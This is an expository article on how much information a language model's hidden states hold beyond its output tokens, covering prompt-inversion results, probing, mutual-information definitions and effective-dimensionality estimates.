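# Measuring the information in a language model's hidden states that its output text does not carry

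## From hidden state to token

A language model writes text one token at a time, a token being a word, a piece of a word or a single character. Before each token, the model computes a large set of vectors called hidden states, each a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, and uses them to score every token that could come next. A reader of the text sees only the chosen tokens. Researchers therefore ask what information the hidden states contain that the text does not, and how to measure it. A developer can use this information to catch an error early if a hidden state shows that an answer is about to come out wrong. Hidden states may also contain private details that the text leaves out, and anyone with access to the states would then have access to those details.

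### One prompt through the model

*Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (Sun, Stolfo and Sachan, 2025) uses three-digit additions such as "327+471=" as prompts for Gemma 2 2B, a small model from Google. Gemma splits numbers into digits, so each of this prompt's eight characters is one token. The right answer is 798, so the first token the model should write is "7".

Gemma is a decoder-only transformer, the design behind most current language models. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, describe its computation as a sequence of simple operations. The model has a fixed vocabulary of tokens and an embedding matrix with one row for each of them. It looks up the row for "3", the row for "2" and so on, and each row becomes the starting vector at that token's position. The vectors then pass through a stack of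 layers. Every layer has an attention block, which brings in information from the same and earlier positions, and a feed-forward block, which works on each position separately. Both blocks add their result to the vector that is already there. For position *i* and layer *l*:

$$x_i^{\text{mid}} = x_i^{l-1} + \text{Attn}^l(x_1^{l-1},\dots,x_i^{l-1}), \qquad x_i^{l} = x_i^{\text{mid}} + \text{FFN}^l(x_i^{\text{mid}})$$

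The running sum is called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) explains that because layers only add to this sum, its value after any layer is the original embedding plus the output of every layer so far. Whatever one layer adds stays there unless a later layer cancels it. From here on, "hidden state" means the value of this sum after one layer at one token position. Gaperon, the model studied in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026), has 32 layers and hidden states of 4,096 numbers each, which makes about 131,000 numbers for every token of the prompt.

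Each position in these models can attend only to itself and earlier positions, so only the equals sign, which comes last, has access to the whole sum. The model's first output token depends directly on the top-layer vector at this position. The hidden states there, before the model produces that token, are the pre-collapse state. The term "collapse" comes from *Intention Collapse* by Vera (2026) and refers to the step from hidden states to a chosen token and, when repeated, to a text. Sun and colleagues plotted the vectors at the equals sign for 800 additions and found that the answer takes shape across the layers. The vectors did not group by the first digit of the sum at layer 15 of 26, but they formed clear clusters at layer 25.

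To get from the last vector to a token, the model multiplies it by an unembedding matrix, which has one column for each token in the vocabulary. The products are the logits, one raw score per token. The softmax function turns the logits *z* into probabilities that sum to one:

$$p_v = \frac{e^{z_v}}{\sum_u e^{z_u}}$$

Suppose the tokens "7", "8" and "6" receive logits of 6, 4 and 3, and all other tokens receive far lower logits. Their probabilities are then about 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04. A decoding rule then picks one token. Greedy decoding takes the most probable token, here "7". Sampling draws a token at random according to the probabilities, so it would pick "8" about one time in nine.

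### Many states, one token

There are 55,050 ordered pairs of three-digit numbers with a sum between 700 and 799. When prompted to add any of these pairs, a model that adds correctly outputs the same first token. It is less clear whether the model also passes through 55,050 different hidden states, since a network could in principle map two prompts to the same vector.

Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, proved that two different prompts almost never produce the same last-position vector. This vector is a real-analytic (very smooth) function of the model's weights, and so is the distance between the vectors of two given prompts. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of weights that a random draw has zero probability of hitting. The proof rules out the first case by constructing weights that give the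 two prompts different vectors. Training starts from random weights, and gradient descent does not move them into the zero-probability set. The proof assumes exact arithmetic, but computers round, so Nikolaou and colleagues also looked for collisions in real models. They compared the last-position vectors of 100,000 prompts, about 5 billion pairs, and found no two that were the same. In the top layer of Llama 3.1 8B, the closest pair was 0.62 apart, while the threshold for counting a pair as a collision was one millionth.

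So the additions give 55,050 vectors but only one token. The vectors can differ in trivial ways, but also in ways that matter to someone deciding whether to trust the answer. If "7", "8" and "6" had logits of 3.1, 3.0 and 1.0, "7" would have a probability of 0.49 and "8" would have 0.45. Greedy decoding would still pick "7", so the reader would see the same digit as when "7" is the clear favorite.

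Researchers often compare the capacity of a token with that of a hidden state. A choice among *V* tokens conveys at most log₂ *V* bits, which is about 15 bits for the 32,000 tokens of Mistral 7B. *A Survey on Latent Reasoning* (Zhu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) compares 15 bits per token with 40,960 bits for a hidden state of 2,560 numbers stored at 16 bits each, a ratio of about 2,700. The larger figure is the most the vector could store, and a vector full of rounding noise would have the same capacity. How much of that capacity a model fills with meaningful information has to be measured.

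### What remains after the choice

Once decoding has picked "7", the program appends it to the prompt and runs the model again for the next token. *The Weight of Silence* (2026), a paper on reasoning in chess models, describes decoding as discarding everything else the hidden state represented. This is true of the top-layer vector but overstates the loss for the model as a whole, because the attention cache can retain some of that information.

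At every layer, attention computes a key vector and a value vector from the hidden state at each position. It compares a later position's query vector with these keys to set the weight of each earlier position, then adds up the values using those weights. Keys and values for earlier positions do not change when a new token arrives, so the software stores them in the attention cache (or KV cache). If the middle layers at the equals sign have already computed that the tens digit is 9, the model can use that result when it writes its second token, even though a reader could not infer it from the "7" in the output.

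*Full-bandwidth Transformer* (Wang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) points out that later positions can use a cached state from layer *l* only in the layers above *l*, and that the top layer's output never enters the cache. Later tokens can therefore use a result that appears late in the stack only in the few layers that remain above it. In Gemma's additions, the clear clusters by digit appeared in these late layers. Only the token itself, which carries about 15 bits, feeds back into the bottom layer.

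Wang and colleagues trained one-billion-parameter models that feed the top-layer vector from the previous step back into the bottom layer along with the chosen token. These models matched or came close to ordinary ones trained on roughly 1.5 times as many tokens. The gain suggests that the vector holds useful information beyond the token, at least in a model whose training rewards using it. It is weaker evidence about what the vector holds in an ordinary model.

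Every key and value in the cache is computed from the tokens so far and the model's weights, so anyone who has both can recompute them. The cache is therefore not a secret channel, but a person who has only the text lacks the results of that computation.

### Three meanings of "output"

Studies that compare hidden states with "the output" use that term in different ways. It can refer to the generated token, such as "7"; the next-token distribution, meaning the full list of probabilities (or the logits they are computed from); or the whole generated text, such as "798" or a page of working that ends in 798.

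The next-token distribution carries much more information than the token chosen from it. *Language Model Inversion* (2023) reports that next-token probabilities contain enough information about the preceding text to reconstruct hidden prompts. This is partly because of the unembedding step. Gaperon's logits, one for each token in its vocabulary, all come from a single vector of 4,096 numbers, so they can vary in at most 4,096 independent ways. Nazir, Finlayson and colleagues (2025), in *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions*, use this fact to compress the entire distribution without loss. As long as the unembedding matrix maps no direction of the vector to zero, the full set of logits also determines the vector. Very little information is therefore lost between the last vector and the distribution, and most of the loss occurs when decoding picks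 one token. However, the logits at one position need not determine the hidden states of lower layers or earlier positions.

An observer who sees only sampled tokens can still estimate the model's output distribution by running the same prompt many times. *Language Model Inversion* shows that this text-only access can be enough to reconstruct a prompt.

Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026) distinguish these levels in *What do your logits know?*. They gave images to models that accept both images and text, and asked for a one-word answer about whether a certain object was present. The answer carries a single bit. The logits for "yes" and "no" can carry somewhat more information, and a longer list of the highest logits can carry more still, including details of the object that were not mentioned in the question. A claim that hidden states contain information missing from "the output"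 can therefore be true if the output means the token, but false if it means the distribution.

Information accumulates over the whole text. If a model is adding two three-digit numbers, a three-digit answer starting with "7" leaves 55,050 possible pairs, and the full answer "798" leaves 599. If the model writes out its working, the text may reveal the exact pair. In most studies, though, the reader already has the prompt, so the information of interest is what the model has computed from it, such as the right answer or whether its own answer will be right.

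### Reading a hidden state

The usual instrument is a probe, a small classifier or regressor trained to predict some property, the target, from hidden states while the model stays fixed. Sun and colleagues took 800 additions, half of which Gemma had got wrong, and trained probes on the vector at the equals sign. In the last layers, several types of probe predicted the digit Gemma was about to write with about 92% accuracy. Probes for the first digit of the *correct* sum also passed 90%. Since half of Gemma's answers were wrong, a probe could not reach that figure by copying Gemma's digit. It also had to be right in at least roughly four in five of the cases Gemma got wrong. A simpler probe, which fitted the digit as a linear function of the vector, did badly on the same hidden states, which suggests that a probe can fail even when the information is present.

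A probe on a vector of several thousand numbers has several thousand weights to adjust, often more than it has examples, and can memorise the answers. Researchers therefore score it on held-out test data, which are examples not used in training. Sun and colleagues trained on 70% of their addition problems and tested on the other 30%. Related examples have to be kept together when the data are split. Fedzechkina and colleagues asked several questions about each image and put all the questions about a given image in the same set, so that no probe was tested on an image used to train it.

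Accuracy is a poor score when one answer is much more common than the other. If a model gets 90% of its problems right, a probe that ignores the hidden state and always predicts success is 90% accurate. Many studies instead report the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which is the probability that a probe scores a randomly chosen positive example higher than a randomly chosen negative one, with ties counting half. Suppose a probe gives three right answers scores of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and two wrong answers scores of 0.5 and 0.2. Five of the six pairs of right and wrong answers are in the right order, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. A probe that separates right from wrong answers perfectly has an AUROC of 1, while one that gives every answer the same score has an AUROC of 0.5.

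In chain of thought (CoT), a model writes out reasoning steps before its answer. This puts into the text some of what would otherwise stay in the hidden states, though the model still writes each step by choosing one token at a time. CoT also makes the answer harder to probe for, because the pre-collapse state comes before the reasoning, perhaps hundreds of tokens before the answer, whereas in "327+471=" it comes immediately before the answer. Sun and colleagues therefore probed each written step. They had Gemma solve word problems that needed only addition, and used the hidden state at each step's equals sign to predict whether the step would be correct, with 80 to 90% accuracy in the later layers.

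Suppose Gemma begins its answer to "327+471=" with "6" instead of "7". A reader of the output sees only the wrong digit. Someone with access to the hidden states might find information that the output lacks, such as the correct digit or a sign that the answer would be wrong, or might find neither.

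## What it means for information to be lost

To compare a hidden state with the token chosen from it, researchers need a unit of information that applies to both. They usually take it from information theory, which measures information as a reduction in uncertainty. The uncertainty about a variable *X*, before anyone sees its value, is its entropy:

$$H(X) = -\sum_x p(x)\log_2 p(x)$$

Here *p(x)* is the probability of the value *x*, and the result is in bits. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. A coin that lands heads 89% of the time has an entropy of only 0.5 bits, since someone who always guesses heads will usually be right.

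The conditional entropy *H(X | Y)* is the average uncertainty about *X* that remains for someone who knows *Y*. Mutual information is the difference between the two:

$$I(X;Y) = H(X) - H(X\mid Y)$$

The mutual information between *X* and *Y* is the same in both directions, is zero when they are independent, and cannot exceed the entropy of either.

The data processing inequality limits how mutual information changes along a chain of steps. If an output *O* depends on a variable *Z* only through a state *S*, then

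$$I(O;Z) \le I(S;Z)$$

No later processing of *S* can add information about *Z*. The top-layer vector at the last position meets the condition for the next token, because the model computes the logits from that vector alone and the decoding rule adds at most some random noise. A vector from a middle layer less obviously meets it, since the layers above also draw on earlier positions.

### The loss about a target

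The information lost about a target *Z* between a hidden state *S* and an output *O* is then

$$\text{Loss}(Z) = I(S;Z) - I(O;Z)$$

The amount of information lost depends on which facts we are measuring information about (the target), so a figure for it means little unless we name the target. Suppose a model receives photographs, half of which show a dog. Half are also taken indoors, independently of whether they show a dog. The hidden state holds both facts, and the model correctly answers "yes" or "no" when asked whether there is a dog. The state carries two bits about the pair of facts and the answer carries one, so one bit is lost. If the target is only whether there is a dog, no information is lost.

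Now suppose that the model writes the wrong word 11% of the time, at random. A reader who sees the answer is still uncertain about the dog by

$$-0.11\log_2 0.11 - 0.89\log_2 0.89 \approx 0.50 \text{ bits}$$

The token now carries only about half a bit about the dog, and the information lost about the pair of facts rises to one and a half bits. Measured in bits, an answer that is right 89% of the time is halfway between a coin toss and a perfect answer, even though 89% is much closer to 100% than to 50%.

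### Randomness in the choice

The information that a token carries about the prompt *X* is

$$I(X;O) = H(O) - H(O\mid X)$$

The last term is the next-token entropy given the prompt, which anyone with the model's probabilities can compute. It is not a reliable measure of what the token leaves out. In the photograph example, it gives the right figure for the dog, half a bit. But it would still be half a bit if the hidden state held nothing about the indoor scene, so it does not measure the loss of that fact.

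The additions from the previous section show how much the two quantities can differ. There are 810,000 ordered pairs of three-digit numbers, so a prompt that adds a random pair has an entropy of 19.6 bits. Under greedy decoding, a model that adds correctly always writes the same first digit for the same prompt, so the entropy of the token given the prompt is zero. Across all prompts, however, the first digit has an entropy of only 2.05 bits, partly because 60% of the sums exceed 999 and start with "1". The token therefore leaves out the other 17.6 bits of information about the prompt.

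In the opposite case, a prompt asks for a random digit and the model gives all ten digits the same probability, so the next-token entropy is 3.3 bits. The hidden state never held the digit that the sampler drew, so decoding discarded no information about it. Next-token entropy measures the randomness from sampling, which can make the token less informative about the prompt, but it does not measure how much information the hidden state held.

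### Who lacks the information

For a reader who already knows *K*, the information that the hidden state would add about a target is *I(S; Z | K)*, which depends on *K*. A reader who has only the output "7" cannot tell which of 55,050 additions produced it, an uncertainty of 15.7 bits that the hidden state could remove.

A reader who also has the prompt can add the two numbers, so the hidden state provides no further information about the correct sum. The state could still help the reader predict whether the model will get the sum wrong, because that depends on the model's weights as well as the prompt.

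A reader who has the prompt and the weights, and knows that decoding is greedy, can recompute every hidden state and the attention cache. The hidden states therefore give this reader zero additional bits about any target, so the reader has lost no information in the strict information-theoretic sense. The same is largely true under sampling if the reader also has the generated tokens. In practice, though, a reader can recompute a vector of several thousand numbers without knowing how to interpret it.

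### Different prompts, different states

The first term of the loss, *I(S; Z)*, depends on how much of the prompt the hidden state preserves. Nikolaou and colleagues published a proof in October 2025 that two different prompts almost never lead to the same last-position vector. If so, this vector identifies the prompt and therefore preserves all of it.

Besides random starting weights, the theorem assumes a finite vocabulary and a finite maximum prompt length. It also assumes that every component of the network is real-analytic, which holds for activation functions such as GELU and for normalization layers that add a small positive constant before dividing. Finally, it assumes that training consists of a finite number of gradient descent steps with step sizes between 0 and 1.

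Training needs a separate argument because it moves the weights away from their random starting point and could in principle move them to values where two prompts collide. One step of gradient descent changes the weights θ to θ − η∇*L*(θ), where *L* is the training loss and η is the step size. To reach the collision set with nonzero probability, the step would have to map a set of weights with positive volume into a set with zero volume. The Jacobian determinant gives the factor by which a step expands or shrinks volume near a point. Nikolaou and colleagues show that this determinant is a real-analytic function of the weights and is nonzero for at least one setting of them, so it can be zero only on a set of zero volume. Everywhere else the step is locally invertible and cannot collapse positive volume to zero. The same reasoning applies to each later step.

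A developer can still cause collisions by giving two tokens the same row in the embedding matrix. Prompts that differ only in those tokens then produce identical states.

### Rebuilding the prompt from the states

Nikolaou and colleagues also turned the result into an algorithm, SIPIT, which reconstructs a prompt from the hidden states of one layer. It needs the model's weights and the states at every position. The state at the first position depends only on the first token, so SIPIT tries tokens from the vocabulary until one of them reproduces that state. It then keeps that token and searches for the second one in the same way, continuing to the end of the prompt.

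Searching one position at a time makes the search feasible. With a vocabulary of 32,000, recovering a ten-token prompt takes at most 320,000 trials, even though there are about 10⁴⁵ possible prompts of that length. SIPIT also uses gradients to choose which tokens to try first. On 100 prompts of 20 tokens each, it recovered every token from the states of the 2019 model GPT-2 Small, in an average of 28 seconds per prompt. Trying tokens in random order also recovered every token but took more than an hour per prompt. On a version of Mistral 7B with weights rounded to 4 bits, SIPIT tried only about 60 of the 32,000 tokens per position and again made no errors.

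The pre-collapse state is a harder case because it includes only the last position. Nikolaou and colleagues note that the prompt can in principle be recovered from the last-position vector, but they leave an efficient method to future work. *Hidden-State Privacy Has an Empty Middle* (Bell, 2026) overstates what SIPIT can do by describing it as working from that vector. The obvious way to recover the prompt from that vector alone is to search through all 10⁴⁵ prompts.

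Later work shows that recovery depends heavily on the method, even when the states at all positions are available. In *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, Słowikowski and Majewski (2026) searched for each token of a prompt by continuously adjusting an embedding vector and matching it to a real token only at the end. On ten-token web texts and GPT-2 Small, this method recovered 66.9% of the prompts exactly. With more optimization steps and a longer list of candidate tokens, it recovered 97.5%. Most of the failures involved common function words, whose embeddings have many close neighbors. SIPIT recovered all 100 prompts on which Słowikowski and Majewski compared the two methods, so the states did contain the words that their method missed.

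### What finite precision changes

The theorem assumes exact arithmetic, but a machine can store only finitely many floating-point values for each weight, and a continuous random draw produces one of those values with probability zero. So, strictly speaking, the theorem guarantees nothing about a model on an actual machine. The evidence for such models comes from collision tests.

Besides the test on 100,000 prompts described earlier, Nikolaou and colleagues took the ten prompts whose vectors were closest together, appended every token in the vocabulary to each, and compared the resulting vectors. They found no collisions among more than 343 billion pairs per model for GPT-2 Small and Gemma 3 1B. Rounding the weights of larger models to 8 or 4 bits did not produce collisions either.

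Rounding the hidden states themselves is more damaging, because it limits the values a state can take. *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (2025) counts near-collisions, meaning pairs of prompts whose last-position vectors lie within a small distance of each other. In Llama 3.1 8B at full precision, near-collisions occur only in the early layers and only at the loosest of three distance thresholds. With activations rounded to 4 bits, they occur at every depth, and their number rises sharply in the last third of the layers.

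Some collisions must exist even at ordinary precision. A vector of 4,096 numbers with 16 bits each has at most 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶ possible values. With a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens, there are more possible prompts of 3,900 tokens than that, so some of them must share a vector. This does not conflict with the tests, because almost all prompts of that length are strings of random tokens that nobody would write.

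Noise has a similar effect to rounding. Bell trained a model to reconstruct prompts from GPT-2's states and recovered 94% of them exactly. After he added random noise to the states, scaled for each coordinate according to how sensitive the output was to that coordinate, the same method recovered none. This noise reduces mutual information without necessarily bringing it to zero, so the state may still be informative even if one reconstruction method fails. Bell also tested 1,536 settings of Gaussian noise against a stronger attacker that knew how the noise was distributed and tried to pick the right prompt from a list. None of the settings gave both moderate privacy and moderately accurate predictions.

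### Why total information is not enough

If rounding is left aside, the theorem fixes the first term of the loss. The hidden state is a function of the prompt, so it cannot hold more information about a target than the prompt does. The prompt is also a function of the hidden state, so the state cannot hold less. Therefore

$$I(S;Z) = I(X;Z), \qquad \text{Loss}(Z) = I(X;Z) - I(O;Z)$$

Under this definition, the data processing inequality also holds for middle layers, which settles the earlier doubt about them. But the definition no longer includes the hidden state. The loss now depends only on the prompt and the output, so it is the same for every layer.

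This holds even without training, since the theorem covers networks with random weights. Given "327+471=", such a network produces a vector that no other prompt produces, so the vector determines the sum, 798, just as the vector in a trained model that can add does. The mutual information between the state and the correct sum is therefore the same in both networks. A simple probe may be able to read the answer from the trained model's state, but a reader of the random network's state would have to recover the two numbers and then add them.

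Nikolaou and colleagues conclude that when a probe fails, "it is not because the information is missing". This is correct for mutual information, but it is equally true of a network that has learned nothing. It leaves open whether the model has computed the target or only kept the information needed to compute it. A measure has to restrict how the target may be decoded from the hidden state to distinguish these cases. Measures of usable information do this by fixing a class of predictors.

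### The bandwidth argument

A popular argument that text carries little of what is in a model's hidden states relies on the storage capacities compared in the previous section. If a model has hidden states of 4,096 numbers at 16 bits each and a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens (roughly the figure Nikolaou and colleagues give for Llama 3.1 8B), a state can hold 65,536 bits and a token about 17. Nearly everything in the state therefore appears to be lost when the model writes a token.

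Chen, Leong and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Effective Supervision in Latent Chain-of-Thought*, put the argument more carefully, for models that reason in continuous vectors instead of written steps. They let *R* stand for the reasoning that a task requires, *C* for a written chain of *N* tokens, and *L* for a chain of *T* steps with *g* vectors of *d* numbers each. For a prompt *x* and a vocabulary of size |*V*|,

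$$I(R;C\mid x) \le N\log_2|V|, \qquad I(R;L\mid x) \le T\,g\,d\,B_{\text{eff}}$$

where *B*<sub>eff</sub> is the number of reliable bits per number. Both inequalities are correct. The conclusion that text must lose most of the reasoning needs further premises, and these are weaker.

One premise is that the state fills its storage, but Chen and colleagues warn that the vectors may hold noise and spurious correlations, and their *B*<sub>eff</sub> may be far below 16. Even without noise, a hidden state can have no more entropy than the prompt, because it is a function of the prompt. In the addition example, the prompt has 19.6 bits of entropy, so the vector at the equals sign carries at most 19.6 bits about anything, even though it has more than 65,000 bits of storage. Both inequalities also condition on the prompt. If a model computes its vectors without any random step, the prompt determines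 them completely, so *I(R; L | x)* is zero however large the bound on the right may be.

The 17 bits for a token are also an upper limit. A token carries that much only if all 128,256 possible tokens are equally likely, and the first digit of a sum carries just 2.05 bits. Because both figures in the comparison are upper limits, the difference between them puts no bound on the difference between the actual amounts of information.

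The argument also compares one state with one token, while a model can write thousands of tokens. At 17 bits each, about 3,900 tokens have the same capacity as the whole vector, and many tasks need far less. *Agent Memory as Rate-Limited Filtering* (2026) calculates how much a program built on a language model must store to keep track of a changing situation. In its test problem, the answer is 110 to 281 bits, which could theoretically fit into 7 to 17 tokens. However, the shortest natural-language notes that the model could read reliably took about 20 tokens for each component of the situation. The model needs redundant wording to read the notes, so they are longer than the bit count suggests, but they still carry the information.

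The bandwidth argument supports only a modest conclusion. A single token can carry at most about 17 bits, so if a hidden state holds more than that about a target, one token cannot report all of it. Whether a state does hold more has to be measured.

### Attempts to count the bits

Counting the bits in a hidden state is difficult because its values are practically continuous. The usual entropy formula is a sum over discrete values, each with its own probability. Differential entropy, the continuous counterpart, replaces the sum with an integral over a probability density, but the result depends on the scale of the numbers. Doubling every number in a 4,096-dimensional vector raises the differential entropy by 4,096 bits without adding any information. Cho, Yang and colleagues (2026) add in *Binary Autoencoder for Mechanistic Interpretability of Large Language Models* that, in practice, density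 estimates in so many dimensions are inaccurate and the computation needed for the integral grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

Researchers therefore turn the states into discrete values first. In *Learning Is Forgetting*, Conklin, Hosking and colleagues (2026) scale every vector to length one and place reference points at random on the unit sphere. They then give each vector a set of weights over the reference points, with larger weights for points in a similar direction. Averaging these weights over many vectors gives a probability for each point, and they compute the entropy of these probabilities. They divide the entropy by its largest possible value, so their results range from 0 to 1 and are not in bits.

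To get mutual information with the input, Conklin and colleagues subtract the average entropy among vectors that share the same input from the entropy of all the vectors. Since most long passages occur only once in any sample, they define "the same input" as the same run of one to four tokens. They used this measure to follow OLMo 2 7B, an open model, through its training. The information in the model's states about the input first rose and then slowly fell, while the states stayed informative about the text to come. Conklin and colleagues describe this as compression.

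Cho and colleagues trained a small network, an autoencoder, to translate each hidden state into a string of zeros and ones and back. The training rewards accurate reconstruction and penalizes both entropy in the strings and pairs of digits that vary together. If the digits are nearly independent, the sum of their separate entropies is a fair estimate of the total. The researchers checked the method on artificial vectors made by switching *r* fixed directions on or off at random, which have an entropy of exactly *r* bits. The estimates were close to *r*, but clearly too high when the autoencoder was trained without the penalties.

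Cho and colleagues then applied the method to 262,144 passages in Llama 3.2 1B. In each layer, the entropy of the states grew with the number of preceding tokens and then leveled off, at a higher value in deeper layers. They infer that each layer has a fixed bandwidth and drops or distorts whatever exceeds it. Estimates above 18 bits call for some caution, because 18 bits are enough to number all 262,144 states in the sample. Any higher estimate relies on the digits being independent across text that the sample does not contain.

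Both sets of findings seem to contradict the theorem that a state never drops anything because the measures are coarse. The theorem treats two vectors that differ by a tiny amount as distinct, but Conklin's reference points give them almost the same weights, and Cho's autoencoder may give them the same string. These estimates measure variation large enough to survive a particular kind of rounding. This may well be closer to what the rest of the network can use, but it is a different quantity from the mutual information in the definition of loss, and its value depends on how the researcher rounds.

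Another result from Cho and colleagues illustrates the difference between exact information and estimated entropy. They gave Llama solved examples of judging whether a film review is positive, followed by a new review. Adding examples makes the prompt longer, so the exact information in the last state can only grow, but the estimated entropy of that state fell. They suggest that the examples help the model suppress details irrelevant to the task.

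### Counting only what helps prediction

A more selective approach is to count the information that a model needs in order to predict the coming text. Herrmann, Csordás and Schmidhuber (2025), in *Measuring In-Context Computation Complexity via Hidden State Prediction*, insert an extra layer, called PHi, into the middle of a network. The layer encodes each hidden state *h*<sub>t</sub> as a noisy code *z*<sub>t</sub>, and the layers above receive only what they can reconstruct from this code. A second component of the layer predicts each code from the earlier ones. The measure is the divergence between the distribution of the code given the state and the distribution predicted from the past:

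$$L_{\text{PHi}}(t) = D_{\text{KL}}\big(q(z_t\mid h_t)\,\|\,p(z_t\mid z_1,\dots,z_{t-1})\big)$$

It measures the new information at step *t* in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits). The sum over a text is the description length of the codes, which is the number of nats needed to write them all down. Training keeps this number low while preserving accurate predictions, which tends to remove details from the code that are irrelevant to later tokens.

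Herrmann and colleagues tested the layer on sequences where they knew how much the network had to work out. Some sequences were memorized, some followed a small set of familiar rules, some followed new rules that the network had to infer on the spot, and some were random. Next-token loss was highest for the random sequences, although a network can do nothing useful with them. The PHi measure was high only for the sequences with new rules. Among these, it rose with the complexity of the rules (a correlation of 0.37 after controlling for next-token loss).

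This is better evidence about relevant information than an estimate of total entropy, but it describes the codes in a modified network. When Herrmann and colleagues added the layer to an already trained Llama model, placing it among the lower layers made predictions considerably worse. A low score there could mean that the original states held little relevant information or that the new layer failed to pass it on.

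One can also calculate how many bits a state must hold without measuring any states. *Recursive Memory for Prediction and Generation* (Feng and Meng, 2026) does this for recurrent models, which carry a fixed-size state from one token to the next and cannot access earlier tokens. For example, a model might track how many of the last 512 binary symbols were ones. The count fits in ten bits, but to update it, the model has to subtract the symbol that drops out of the window. The state must therefore hold all 512 symbols for the count to stay exact on every sequence. A state can thus need far more information than its current output conveys, because later outputs depend on it.

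Feng and Meng find a similar gap for prediction. Their simplest source of text switches at random between two hidden conditions, each with its own probabilities for the next symbol. A state needs on the order of log(1/ε) bits to answer any single question about the future with error ε, however distant that future is. It needs on the order of log(*T*/ε) bits to generate *T* symbols with a total error of ε, because small errors in the successive predictions add up. In one example with ε = 0.1, 5 bits are enough to answer any single question and 12 bits are enough to generate 10,000 symbols. The number of bits needed no longer depends on *T* if the permitted error grows with the length of the text, or if the generator can keep a random choice of its own that the output does not reveal.

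Feng and Meng derive a lower bound of the same kind for a recurrent model that imitates a larger language model. With *b* bits of state, the imitator can produce at most 2<sup>*b*</sup> different next-token distributions at each step for a given prompt, and each distribution it has to approximate adds to its error. How many bits this implies for real language models depends on how varied their predictions are, which they leave as an empirical question. Everything that persists between tokens counts toward *b*, including an attention cache, so the relevant state in a transformer is much larger than one vector. The bound also depends on whether the imitator can reread the prompt. If the prompt is a single random bit and the task is to repeat it, the model needs one bit of memory if it cannot reread the prompt and none if it can.

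## Effective dimensionality

Because the bits in a hidden state are hard to count, many studies count directions instead. A state of 4,096 numbers is a point in a 4,096-dimensional space, but the states a model produces for real prompts may vary mostly along a few directions. Effective dimensionality estimates the number of these directions. Computing it requires no labels or trained probe, and researchers often take a higher value as a sign of a richer state. Vera uses it this way for pre-collapse states.

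### The participation ratio

The most common estimate is the participation ratio. The researcher runs *N* prompts and records one hidden state for each, always from the same layer and position. The next step is to subtract the mean of all *N* vectors from each one, so that only the differences between prompts remain. The centered vectors *h̃*<sub>i</sub> then give a covariance matrix, which records how strongly each pair of coordinates varies together:

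$$C = \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\tilde h_i \tilde h_i^{\top}$$

The eigenvectors of this matrix are perpendicular directions, called principal components, and each eigenvalue λ is the variance of the states along one of them. The participation ratio is

$$\text{PR} = \frac{\left(\sum_j \lambda_j\right)^2}{\sum_j \lambda_j^2}$$

If the states vary along four directions with a variance of 4 along each, the ratio is 256/64, or 4. If the variances are 97, 1, 1 and 1, it is 10,000/9,412, or about 1.06. The states span four dimensions in both cases, but in the second almost all of the variance lies along one direction.

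### Other estimates

Several other estimates use the same eigenvalues. Let *p*<sub>j</sub> be the share of the total variance along direction *j*. The effective rank is the exponential of the entropy of these shares, exp(−Σ *p*<sub>j</sub> ln *p*<sub>j</sub>). *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training* (Li, Agrawal and colleagues) uses it under the name RankMe. The stable rank is the total variance divided by the largest eigenvalue. Other researchers count the principal components needed to reach a fixed share of the variance, such as 98%.

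The third column of the table below shows how far these estimates can diverge. It describes states with half their variance along one direction and the other half spread evenly over 1,000 others.

| Estimate | 4, 4, 4, 4 | 97, 1, 1, 1 | Half in one direction, half in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable rank | 4 | 1.03 | 2 |
| Participation ratio | 4 | 1.06 | 4 |
| Effective rank | 4 | 1.18 | 63 |
| Components for 98% of variance | 4 | 2 | 961 |

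A formula in Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2025), in *Layer by Layer*, explains the order of the first three rows. They define a family of entropies

$$S_\alpha = \frac{1}{1-\alpha}\log\sum_j p_j^{\alpha}$$

in which a higher α gives less weight to small eigenvalues. The exponential of *S*<sub>α</sub> is the effective rank as α approaches 1, the participation ratio at α = 2 and the stable rank as α goes to infinity. Some versions of the effective rank use singular values, which are proportional to the square roots of the eigenvalues. This change alone raises the figure for the second spectrum from 1.18 to 2.2.

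All of these estimates count straight directions. Points on a circle vary along two directions, so their participation ratio is 2, even though a single number, the angle, locates each point. A long curve that bends through hundreds of dimensions would have a participation ratio in the hundreds.

Neighbor-based estimators can handle such curves because they look only at short distances. TwoNN finds the distance from each point to its nearest neighbor, *r*₁, and to its second-nearest, *r*₂. If the points fill a *d*-dimensional surface evenly at this scale, the number of points within a distance *r* grows as *r*<sup>d</sup>, and it follows that

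$$P\!\left(\frac{r_2}{r_1} > x\right) = x^{-d}, \qquad \hat d = \frac{N}{\sum_i \ln (r_{2,i}/r_{1,i})}$$

For half of the points on a line, the second-nearest neighbor is more than twice as far away as the nearest, but in ten dimensions this is true of only one point in 1,024. The Levina–Bickel estimator applies the same reasoning to the *k* nearest neighbors of each point and averages the results. Vera uses both methods to check the participation ratio.

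These methods can give different estimates at different distances. In *Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers*, Cheng, Doimo and colleagues (2024) explain that noise usually hides the true dimension at very short distances, while the curvature of the surface can distort the estimate at long ones. They therefore use GRIDE, an extension of TwoNN that compares the distance to neighbor 2*k* with the distance to neighbor *k*. They increase *k* and look for a range over which the estimate stays roughly constant.

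### A property of a set

Effective dimensionality describes how the hidden states in a set differ from each other, so a single state has none. Centering a set of one vector turns that vector into zeros, which leaves no variance to divide among directions. The estimate therefore cannot measure how much information one state holds about its prompt.

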